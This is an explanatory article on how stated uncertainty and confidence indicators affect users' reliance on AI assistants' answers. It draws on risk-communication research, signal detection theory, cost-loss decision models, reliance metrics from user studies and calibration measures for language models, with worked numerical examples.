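# How stated uncertainty changes reliance on AI answers: evidence from risk communication and from user studies

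## Stated uncertainty: the duty to inform and the fear of discouraging action

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write fluently, and their wrong answers can read much like their right ones. Developers can add a confidence indicator, which shows how sure the system is and is meant to help a user decide when to act on an answer and when to check it first. The indicator may be a hedge, which is wording inside the answer that weakens a claim ("I'm not sure, but"), or it may be a percentage, a label or coloured highlighting. People who write flood warnings, drug leaflets and intelligence estimates had to convey uncertainty long before chatbots existed.

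Suppose a traveller asks an assistant when the last train home leaves. The assistant could answer "The last train leaves at 23:40", "I'm not certain, but I think the last train leaves at 23:40", or "The last train leaves at 23:40 (70% sure)".

With the plain answer, the traveller has only a general opinion of the assistant to rely on. The hedge is a reason to check the timetable, but it is hard to tell how strong a reason. The percentage, if accurate, means a three in ten chance of error. A traveller who would spend the night on a bench if the answer were wrong should then check, because checking takes a minute. Someone with a friend nearby who has offered a lift can skip it. Both choices are reasonable at 70% because the two travellers have different action thresholds. An action threshold is the probability of being right above which accepting an answer is better than checking it, and it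 depends on how bad an error would be and how much effort a check would take.

### The duty to inform

Risk communication is the study and practice of telling people about hazards, and how well those hazards are understood, so that they can decide for themselves. It draws on psychology as much as on statistics. For example, in *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), the Institute of Medicine told US regulators to consider an audience's technical expertise, biases and social trust before deciding how to describe uncertainty.

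In *Communicating Uncertainty* (2012), Baruch Fischhoff, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that scientists, public health officials and intelligence analysts owe decision makers a candid account of what they do and do not know. Expert knowledge has little practical value, he argued, unless the people who receive it know how sound it is. He also warned that advice can do harm by producing unwarranted confidence or by being "so hesitant that other, overstated claims push it aside". By his reasoning, an AI assistant that hedges every answer could drive its users to a worse source that sounds surer.

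One of Fischhoff's examples is avian flu. In October 2005, he and his colleagues asked two groups how likely the H5N1 virus was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts put the probability at around 10%. Experts in technology, whom Fischhoff treats as a very clever lay audience, gave higher figures. He thinks they had probably seen how worried the health experts were and inferred that the event was likely. A 10% chance was reason enough to worry, given an expected death rate of 15% among those infected. Fischhoff could not find the probability anywhere in the press coverage. Without it, people could not tell whether the alarm was about a likely event or an unlikely but terrible one, and officials risked looking like alarmists when no pandemic came.

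### Why experts hold back

Fischhoff considered why experts are reluctant to state their uncertainty. Some feel that a number would convey more precision than they have. He answered that decision makers who get no statement of uncertainty must guess at it, and may guess too high or too low. Other experts think their doubts are obvious. In response, he cited psychological research on how much people overestimate what others already know, and a story from Sherman Kent, a founder of intelligence analysis. In 1951, US analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or from 20% to 80%.

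Many experts also doubt that the public can handle probabilities. Fischhoff conceded that plenty of people fail tests of numeracy, but those tests mostly involve calculations without context. His counterexample is rain forecasts, where people have a feeling for what 70% means but are confused about the event it describes. It could mean rain for 70% of the day, rain over 70% of the area, or a 70% chance of measurable rain at the weather station, which is the definition used in the United States. AI answers can cause the same confusion. "70% sure" after four paragraphs of advice could refer to the main recommendation or to every statement in the answer.

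Experts may also withhold their uncertainty for fear of punishment, if they expect their superiors to reward bravado or waffling over candour. Fischhoff wanted organisations to reward well-judged statements of confidence, and he argued that a recorded probability protects the expert, since nobody can later accuse her of having been surer than she was. Some experts would gladly state their uncertainty but never learned how, and for them he recommended standard methods. For example, an expert can give a low and a high value for a quantity, chosen so that the truth should fall outside the range one time in ten. Anyone can later count how often the truth fell outside her ranges.

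These replies are arguments, and Fischhoff only summarised the behavioural research behind them. He also wrote mainly for officials who can question their advisers, and admitted that the general public can only hope for better service. A chatbot user is somewhere in between, because she can ask follow-up questions but is putting them to the system whose reliability is in doubt. Fischhoff's reluctant experts mostly have a sense of their own uncertainty and keep it to themselves, whereas an AI developer must first get a usable measure of confidence from the model.

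### What the user has to decide

How much uncertainty to state, and about what, depends on the decision, a point Fischhoff and his colleague Alex Davis developed in a 2014 paper. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, people may be looking for a signal (such as whether to evacuate before a hurricane), choosing among fixed options (such as medical treatments), or learning how things work so that they can create their own options.

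Questions to an AI assistant fall into the same kinds. A parent who asks whether a child's fever needs a doctor tonight is looking for a signal. One probability may be enough, because the parent only has to decide whether the danger of waiting justifies the trip. A shop owner who asks which of two accounting packages to buy has fixed options and needs to know how uncertain the assistant's information is about each. Learning that the two are close and that the prices may be out of date is more useful to the owner than "70% sure it's the first." A residents' group that asks why its basement floods, to work out what could be done, is creating options. It will build on the explanation, so it needs to know which steps are weak, and a single probability for the whole answer would not show that.

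### Calibration and resolution

One of two ways to judge stated probabilities is by their calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matches the rate of success. US rain forecasters are well calibrated. Fischhoff, drawing on the work of Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, reported that it rains on 70% of the occasions when they give a 70% chance. They achieve this through practice with quick feedback. Scientific American described how they routinely compare their forecasts with the rain gauge at their station. Foreign policy experts get no such feedback, and Philip Tetlock, who collected their probability judgements for many years, found them generally overconfident. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because one dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain.

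Resolution is how far stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 70% on a third of the days and 10% on the others, and it rains at those rates. These forecasts are also calibrated, but they have resolution because they separate days when rain is likely from days when it isn't.

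An assistant that gets 80% of questions right and adds "80% sure" to every answer is like the first forecaster. Its figure is accurate but doesn't help the user tell which fifth of the answers to check. An assistant can also have the opposite fault. Suppose it shows 99% on answers that are right 80% of the time and 90% on answers that are right 40% of the time. Both figures are far too high, but they rank the two groups correctly, so a user who had learned the pattern would know to check the 90% answers first.

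### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on an AI answer, whereas trust is an attitude. One often occurs without the other. A person may distrust an assistant but use its answer because a deadline is near, or trust it but still check a drug dose because an error would be serious. A survey in which people report less trust after reading a hedge therefore does not show that they would act differently.

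Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. A confidence indicator should lead to calibrated reliance, in which people rely more on answers that are more likely to be right, while allowing for how much harm an error would do. It may instead lead to depressed reliance, in which people rely less on all answers. The two would look the same in a test with only wrong answers, because fewer people would accept an error in either case.

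### Doubt about a claim and doubt about its evidence

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, drew a further distinction between direct and indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is about the claim, and can be expressed as a range around a number or a probability that a statement is true. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence behind the claim. In their example of a criminal trial, the direct uncertainty is about whether the accused is guilty and how strongly an item of evidence, such as a DNA match, points to guilt. The indirect uncertainty is about how good that evidence is, for instance whether the forensic expert is competent or whether the sample could have been contaminated.

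An assistant that answers "between 200 and 250 people attended" is expressing direct uncertainty. If it adds that the only source was a local blog, it is also expressing indirect uncertainty. People easily confuse the two. Van der Bles and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's cancer agency, which places processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans". The category reflects how good the evidence of a link to cancer is, not how dangerous each product is, and the label caused considerable public confusion.

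### The worry about discouraging action

Fischhoff's duty to inform conflicts with a common belief that admitting uncertainty backfires. According to van der Bles and colleagues, many scientists and policy makers tacitly assume that it signals incompetence, encourages critics and lowers trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has proposed instead that such openness could build trust. Van der Bles and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found a limited literature, with some evidence that stating uncertainty does not necessarily put audiences off and that its effect varies with the person and the format.

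The worry that stated uncertainty discourages action is still reasonable. A household that hears that a flood forecast is uncertain may stay put, which has its own risks. Some communicators, known as merchants of doubt, spread doubt on purpose, which suggests that doubt can delay action. With an AI assistant, the loss could be less visible. If nine answers in ten are right and all ten carry a hedge, a user who takes the hedges seriously will waste time checking correct answers or reject some of them. A user who doesn't take them seriously will soon stop noticing them, and will miss the hedge on the wrong answer too.

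The best-known example van der Bles and colleagues' review gives for stating uncertainty partly supports the worry that doing so discourages action. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The Butler Review later found no deliberate distortion, but it found that warnings about the limits of the intelligence had been left out of the public version or were not clear enough in it. Van der Bles and colleagues write that removing the warnings had a dramatic effect on opinion and, in Britain at least, was considered key to paving the way to war. If so, keeping them in would have discouraged action. Few people would now count that as a harm, because investigators found no active weapons programmes after the invasion. A drop in action therefore counts against stating uncertainty only if the action was a good idea. For AI answers, this means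 measuring how a confidence indicator affects reliance on right and wrong answers separately.

### How chatbots signal doubt in late 2026

The leading developers mostly rely on the wording of an answer to convey doubt. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) told them to state uncertainty whenever this would, or should, change what the user does, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. That is close to Fischhoff's view that what people need to know depends on the decision they face. But OpenAI also told its models to use conversational phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. Fischhoff held that experts who prefer words to numbers are putting their own preferences above decision makers' needs, and that most audiences are more likely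 to misunderstand words than numbers. His advice assumes that the numbers are reliable, which has to be shown for a language model.

The same edition ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. OpenAI's ranking does not show how much a hedge worsens a right answer or improves a wrong one, so readers cannot use it to determine how likely an error must be before hedging is worthwhile.

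On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new edition of the Spec, which reorganised the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice. Models do not always follow the Spec. In OpenAI's own evaluation, compliance across all the rules, not just those on uncertainty, was 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

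Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character the company wants them to have. It lists calibration as a component of honesty. *Model Integrity and Character* quotes the passage, which says Claude "tries to have calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning".

Google has put more of the signal outside the text. In 2024 a button in Gemini ran a web search on the statements in an answer. A green highlight meant that the search had found similar content, and an orange one that it had found content likely to differ. These colours measure agreement with web pages, which can share an error, although Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a toolkit for designers, classed them as a visual expression of uncertainty. By May 2026 Google's help page, now titled *View related sources from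 Gemini Apps*, described links to sources within and below some answers. A link makes an answer easier to check but doesn't indicate how much it needs checking. Google also warns users, in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, that Gemini may sometimes produce inaccurate information. That warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

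## How to tell better-placed reliance from less reliance

Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 answers, each with a confidence figure. Sixty are marked "95% sure", and 57 of those are right. The other 40 are marked "55% sure", and 22 of those are right. The figures are calibrated, and they have some resolution because 18 of the assistant's 21 errors are among the 40 less certain answers. Before the developer added the figures, the user couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, so she accepted 90% of each and checked the rest. With the figures, she accepts 73% of all answers.

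Two different changes in her behaviour could explain that fall. The figures may have made her warier of the assistant in general, so that she accepts 73% of the right answers and 73% of the wrong ones (a uniform cut). Or she may have used the figure attached to each answer, and now accept 95% of the confident answers and 40% of the doubtful ones (a selective cut). The selective cut also leaves her accepting 73 answers, 57 confident and 16 doubtful, but these include about 63 of the 79 right answers (80%) and about 10 of the 21 wrong ones (48%).

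The uniform cut, which lowers reliance on right and wrong answers alike, is depressed reliance, while the selective cut, which falls mainly on wrong answers, is a move towards calibrated reliance. A researcher who only counted how often the user followed the assistant would get the same result for both. A test with only wrong answers would not separate them either, and a test with only right answers would make even the selective cut look like a failure, because it would miss the drop in reliance on wrong answers.

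In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. Reporting only overreliance would have made the devil's advocate look like a clear improvement.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 textbook, can separate the two changes. It describes an observer who has to say whether a faint signal is present or there is only noise. Her impressions vary from trial to trial and are stronger on average when there is a signal, but the two ranges overlap, so she needs a cut-off, called the criterion, above which she says yes. Her sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average impression with a signal and the average without one, measured in standard deviations. At a d' of 0, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility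 in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, she cannot tell signal from noise at all. The criterion reflects how readily she says yes, whatever her sensitivity.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to taking advice, where following correct advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm.

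The calculation needs only those two rates. A function called z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where c is the criterion. A negative c means that the user leans towards accepting, and a positive c means that she leans towards rejecting.

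| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the display | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |
| Uniform cut | 73% | 73% | 0 | −0.61 |
| Selective cut | 80% | 48% | 0.88 | −0.39 |

Both cuts moved the criterion, c, towards caution, but only the selective cut raised sensitivity. The selective cut also moved c further, although the user accepts 73 answers either way. This is because c gives equal weight to how she treats right and wrong answers, even though only 21 of the 100 answers are wrong.

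Using the display alone, she can reach a d' of at most about 1.66. She would do this by accepting every confident answer and no doubtful one, which means accepting 72% of the right answers and 14% of the wrong ones. To do better, she would have to know something about the subject herself. A user who knows the subject may have a d' well above 0 before she sees any confidence figure, so an experiment needs a comparison group without the display to measure how much the display adds.

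Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When people had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and in 20% of the cases where it was wrong and their own answer was correct. Those averages give a d' of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about +0.63, which means they were reluctant to take any advice.

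For people like that, relying more on all of the AI's advice can be an improvement. In the hotel review data, the AI was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Berger and colleagues concluded that participants lost out partly because they took too little advice, whether or not they also failed to pick the right advice to take.

### When a check is worth the time

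Signal detection theory doesn't determine where the user should put her criterion, because that depends on the consequences of her mistakes. Weather forecasters have a simple way to work it out, the cost-loss model, which goes back to the early twentieth century, according to Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, an introduction written at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Suppose a road authority can grit the roads tonight at a cost C, and will suffer a loss L if it doesn't and ice forms. If the probability of ice is q, gritting costs C whatever happens, and not gritting costs L × q on average. The authority should therefore grit whenever L × q is greater than C, which is the same as q being greater than C/L.

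For an AI answer, the bad event is an error and the precaution is a check. If the answer has a probability p of being right, it has a probability 1 − p of being wrong. The user should check when

L × (1 − p) > C

which is the same as checking when p is below 1 − C/L. That value is her action threshold.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and always reveals the truth, and an undetected error wastes ten minutes. The threshold for accepting an answer unchecked is then 1 − 2/10, or 80%, so the user should accept the answers marked 95% and check the ones marked 55%. Accepting all 100 answers would lose her 210 minutes, because 21 are wrong. Checking all of them would take 200 minutes. Checking only the 40 answers marked 55% would take 80 minutes, and the three errors among the rest would waste another 30, for a total of 110.

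The same calculation gives the time she loses under her actual behaviour. Before the display, she lost 209 minutes. The uniform cut lowers this only to 207.3 minutes, because the extra time she spends checking nearly cancels the time she saves on errors. The selective cut lowers it to 154.5 minutes.

The result depends heavily on the cost of an error. The table gives the minutes lost on all 100 answers.

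| Cost of one error | Accept everything | Check only the doubtful answers | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 63 | 89 | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 210 | 110 | 200 |
| 60 minutes | 1,260 | 260 | 200 |

If an error wastes less than about 4.4 minutes, even the answers marked 55% are not worth a two-minute check, because 0.45 × 4.4 is about 2. Even the answers marked 95% are worth checking if an error wastes more than 40 minutes, because 0.05 × 40 is 2. The display should change what a sensible user does only between those two values, where some of the figures fall below her threshold for checking and others above it.

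At three minutes per error, the selective cut raises her losses from about 77 minutes to 84. She has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but she now spends time on checks that aren't worth making. At 60 minutes per error, the uniform cut saves her about three hours, even though she is no better at knowing which answers to doubt. She had been accepting far too many answers, and checking all of them would save her the most time. Relying less on right and wrong answers alike can therefore be the correct response to high stakes, but it is a fault when the stakes don't justify it.

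The value of a weather forecast also depends on the user. Richardson examined the centre's yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead. Users with a cost-loss ratio around 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while those with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose the probability at which to act. A label that only tells users to check an answer has the same weakness as a yes-or-no forecast, because the developer has chosen one threshold for everyone.

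Richardson measures the value of a forecast as a share of what perfect information would save. If an error loses the user in the example ten minutes, her best option without any display is to check everything, which takes 200 minutes. With perfect information she would check only the 21 wrong answers, which takes 42 minutes and saves her 158. The display can save her 90 minutes, or 57% of that. This is close to the most favourable case, because a forecast is worth most to users whose cost-loss ratio equals the overall frequency of the bad event, which here means an error that loses about nine and a half minutes. The value can also be negative, in which case ECMWF advises users to ignore the forecast and go by the long-run frequency.

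In practice, ratios are often low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel to load on an aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A chatbot user with a ratio of 0.125 should check anything less than 87.5% likely to be right. But checking an AI answer can be slow, and many errors do little harm, so there is no reason to expect ratios as low as 0.03 for most chatbot questions.

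The arithmetic also shows that resolution can be worth more than accuracy. Suppose a second assistant gets 88 answers right instead of 79 but shows the same confidence on all of them. If each error loses the user ten minutes, the best policy is to accept every answer, which loses 120 minutes in total. With the less accurate assistant and its informative display, the user loses only 110. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used a signal detection model and also found that a less accurate AI can lead to better human decisions if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

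These sums depend on three assumptions. The first is that the stated figures are calibrated. If they aren't, Richardson points out, a forecaster can usually correct them from past results, but a chatbot user rarely has such a record. The second is that the user is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average loss over many answers. Someone who dreads a single bad error would reasonably check more. The third is that a check catches every error. If checks caught only half of all errors, checking a 55% answer would save 2.25 minutes on average, slightly more than the two minutes it takes. If they caught 40%, the user would do better to accept the answer unchecked.

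### The measures researchers use

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decision, which 16 studies reported. Eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formulas. Agreement is the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right, so neither can show whether people relied on it less overall or mainly when it was wrong.

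A study has to measure both overreliance and underreliance to tell better-placed reliance from less reliance. Thirteen of the 22 studies measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance. This gap matters for judging confidence indicators, because an indicator that lowers reliance does harm when it leads people to reject correct answers, which underreliance measures. Definitions also vary. Raees and Papangelis give one formula for overreliance that takes the number of times people changed a correct first answer to a wrong one because of the AI, and divides it by the number of times their first answer differed from the AI's. That figure falls when the AI makes fewer errors, even if people are just as likely to accept each error.

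Scores that combine both kinds of success can mislead too. One such score adds the number of right answers the user accepts to the number of wrong answers she rejects. In the example, she scored 73 out of 100 before the display and 74 after the selective cut. If she checked exactly the 40 doubtful answers, which is the best policy when an error wastes ten minutes, she would score 75. If she accepted everything, she would score 79. Accepting everything scores highest because most answers are right and the score treats a needless check as just as bad as an undetected error.

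*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

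#### Starting from the person's own answer

Someone who agrees with a right answer may not have relied on it at all, since she might have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by having people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then revise if they wished. They ignored cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start and defined two measures on the rest:

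- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which she switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her own answer.

Someone who switched to the AI's answer at random in 30% of disagreements would score 30% on relative AI reliance and 70% on relative self-reliance. A total of 100% therefore indicates no ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, even if one of the scores is high.

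Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict scored 29.6% on relative AI reliance and 71.9% on relative self-reliance. This means they took 29.6% of the right advice and 28.1% of the wrong advice, which gives a d' of about 0.04, so they barely distinguished between the two. The researchers took the higher score as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants scored high on self-reliance because they rejected most advice, right or wrong. In the group that also saw which words had influenced the AI, relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9%, while relative self-reliance was similar, at 69.5%. That corresponds to a d' of about 0.23, a modest gain with borderline statistical support.

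The two-step method is now standard, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it. It suits chatbot users less well than it suits doctors who read a scan before seeing the AI's opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot when the last train leaves usually has no first answer to keep or abandon, and making her guess one changes the task. For such users, it is more natural to compare how often they accept right and wrong answers, with and without the confidence indicator.

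#### Comparing people with an ideal decision maker

All the measures so far judge a decision by whether the answer turned out to be right, so a user who acts sensibly can still score badly. With ten-minute errors, the best policy in the example still accepts three wrong answers, which count as overreliance, and checks 22 right ones, which count as underreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of reliance partly for this reason. That definition does not distinguish mistakes about close calls from mistakes about obvious ones.

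One method compares people with an ideal decision maker who knows the probabilities and makes the best use of them. It starts with two reference points. The baseline is the best result possible under one fixed policy, such as always taking the AI's recommendation. The benchmark is the best result possible when judging case by case. In the running example, where the alternative to accepting the AI's answer is checking it rather than using one's own judgement, the baseline is a loss of 200 minutes and the benchmark is a loss of 110.

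A person can fall short of the benchmark by relying on the AI too much or too little overall, or by relying on it in the wrong cases. To separate these, Guo and colleagues ask how well the ideal decision maker would do if she had to accept the same number of answers as the real person. The user accepts 73. The best choice of 73 is all 60 confident answers and 13 of the doubtful ones, which loses 142.5 minutes. That is 32.5 minutes worse than the benchmark, a difference Guo and colleagues call the reliance loss. Anything the user loses beyond 142.5 minutes is discrimination loss, which comes from accepting a worse set of 73. It is 12 minutes after the selective cut and about 65 after the uniform cut.

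By this standard, the user still relies on the assistant too much. The ideal decision maker would accept 60 answers, so her reduction from 90 to 73 was too small, however she made it.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more than the ideal decision maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and a general warning to rely on it less would have done little to fix that.

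The method can also show that a task is unsuitable for testing confidence indicators. In Lai and Tan's earlier hotel review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it beat nearly everything they did. Even an ideal decision maker gained only slightly from also using human judgement, which left almost no room for a confidence indicator to prove useful.

### What trust ratings and single answers leave out

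Many studies ask people how much they trust or rely on an AI, but these ratings only weakly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-reports accounted for 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even if the correlation were perfect, a general rating of the system could not show whether someone accepted its right answers and caught its wrong ones. The user in the example might report the same drop in trust after either cut.

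Satisfaction doesn't show whether reliance is well placed either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites an experiment in which people found searching with a language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. The paper also distinguishes three things that studies tend to treat as one: whether a person suspects that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Nearly all the studies it reviewed measured whether people acted on the answer, but few directly measured suspicion or checking. If a confidence indicator fails, a study that measures only action can't show whether users missed the indicator, saw it but didn't check the answer, or checked and didn't find the error.

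When each participant in an experiment sees only one AI answer, researchers can compare groups, provided that some participants get a right answer and others a wrong one. But they can't tell whether any one person treats confident and doubtful answers differently, or whether she would start to ignore the uncertainty indicator after seeing many answers. Raees and Papangelis found that most research measures reliance in one-off interactions and provides little evidence of how it changes with experience. Most of the tasks also had a fixed right answer, and the user could only accept or reject the AI's answer. A chatbot's reply, however, may be partly wrong, and a user can keep some of it and check the rest.

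Records of real conversations avoid artificial tasks, but they show only part of what people do. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified how users responded to chatbot answers in 489,283 exchanges. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, users carried on, and the researchers counted this as acceptance. Some of those users may have checked the answer elsewhere, but the records don't include clicks on sources or outside browsing. The researchers also didn't establish which answers were correct, so even if users questioned hedged answers more often, the data wouldn't show whether the answers they questioned were the incorrect ones.

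## Where a language model's confidence comes from

The assistant in the running example marked 60 answers "95% sure" and 40 answers "55% sure", and both figures were accurate. In practice, a developer has to obtain such figures from a language model, which was trained to predict text and has no built-in measure of its own reliability. The developer can read the probabilities that the model assigns to words, prompt the model to state its confidence, compare several of its answers to the same question, or train a second model to predict errors. With any of these methods, the figures can guide a user only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

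### How researchers score confidence figures

The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far stated confidence departs from the actual success rate. A researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − pₖ|

where N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in group k, pₖ is the average confidence stated in that group, and aₖ is the share of the group that is right. The sign Σ means adding up over all groups. In the running example the ECE is 0, because 95% of the first group and 55% of the second are right.

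The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, measures how well the figures separate right answers from wrong ones. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. Then

AUROC = P(the right answer has the higher figure) + ½ × P(the figures are equal)

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The example has 79 × 21 = 1,659 such pairs. The right answer has the higher figure in 1,026 of them and the two are equal in 567, so the AUROC is 0.79. (It matches the assistant's accuracy only by coincidence.)

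The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of all answers that are right, and all answers in a group have the same stated confidence. Fischhoff, in his essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, used the names calibration, resolution and knowledge for the three kinds of performance. To illustrate why accuracy is not enough, he noted that a forecaster in Oregon's Willamette Valley would often be right just by predicting rain all winter.

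The table gives scores for three confidence displays on the same 100 answers. One shows the accurate figures, another shows the assistant's average accuracy for every answer, and the third replaces 95% with 99% and 55% with 90%.

| Display | ECE | AUROC | Calibration part | Resolution part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 55% | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.1275 |
| Always 79% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.1659 |
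| 99% or 90% | 0.164 | 0.79 | 0.0500 | 0.0384 | 0.1775 |

The constant 79% is calibrated but useless, like the forecast of a 30% chance of rain every morning, yet it gets a better Brier score than the overconfident display. A developer with a record of past answers could correct the overconfident display by relabelling 99% as 95% and 90% as 55%, but relabelling can't fix the constant one. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a confidence indicator will help anyone, unless the researcher also reports the AUROC or the resolution.

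### Token probabilities

A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and it gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. If a multiple-choice question has options A to D and the model gives C a probability of 0.8, the developer can use 0.8 as the confidence figure with almost no extra computation.

These probabilities tend to start out calibrated because of how pretraining works. The model learns from a large body of text, and its loss on each token is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a phrase continues with "Paris" 70% of the time. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 90% has an average loss of about 0.76, while one that gives it 70% averages about 0.61. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the model's probability for "Paris" towards 70%.

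Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why a weak form of calibration is normal after pretraining. They also reprinted OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers, and users only use the model after this stage.

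More recently, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24 that look alike. The tokens that expressed the AI's choice had an average probability of 0.97, but only 53% of its choices were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.44, equal to the gap between those two numbers.

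When an answer is in free text, token probabilities also measure how likely the model is to use a particular wording, not how likely the answer is to be right. An assistant could write the time of the last train as "23:40", "11.40 pm" or "twenty to midnight". If it splits its probability among the three, each looks doubtful even when the model gives almost no probability to any other time. The probability can instead be too high when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the reasoning has arrived at 23:40, the model may give "23:40" a probability near 1, however weak the reasoning was.

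### Asking the model

A developer can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, even without access to token probabilities. Poelitz and colleagues had the AI state probabilities over the candidate pieces separately from its move. These stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.15, a third of the error from token probabilities, and an AUROC of 0.65. The paper also cites Tian and colleagues, who found that the stated probabilities of models trained on human feedback can be better calibrated than their token probabilities.

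An AUROC of 0.65 is still modest. It means that in a random pair of one right and one wrong placement, the stated belief would be higher for the right one about two times in three. This may be because a stated percentage is itself generated text. The model produces "90%" in the same way as it produces "23:40", so the percentage can be wrong for the same reasons as the time.

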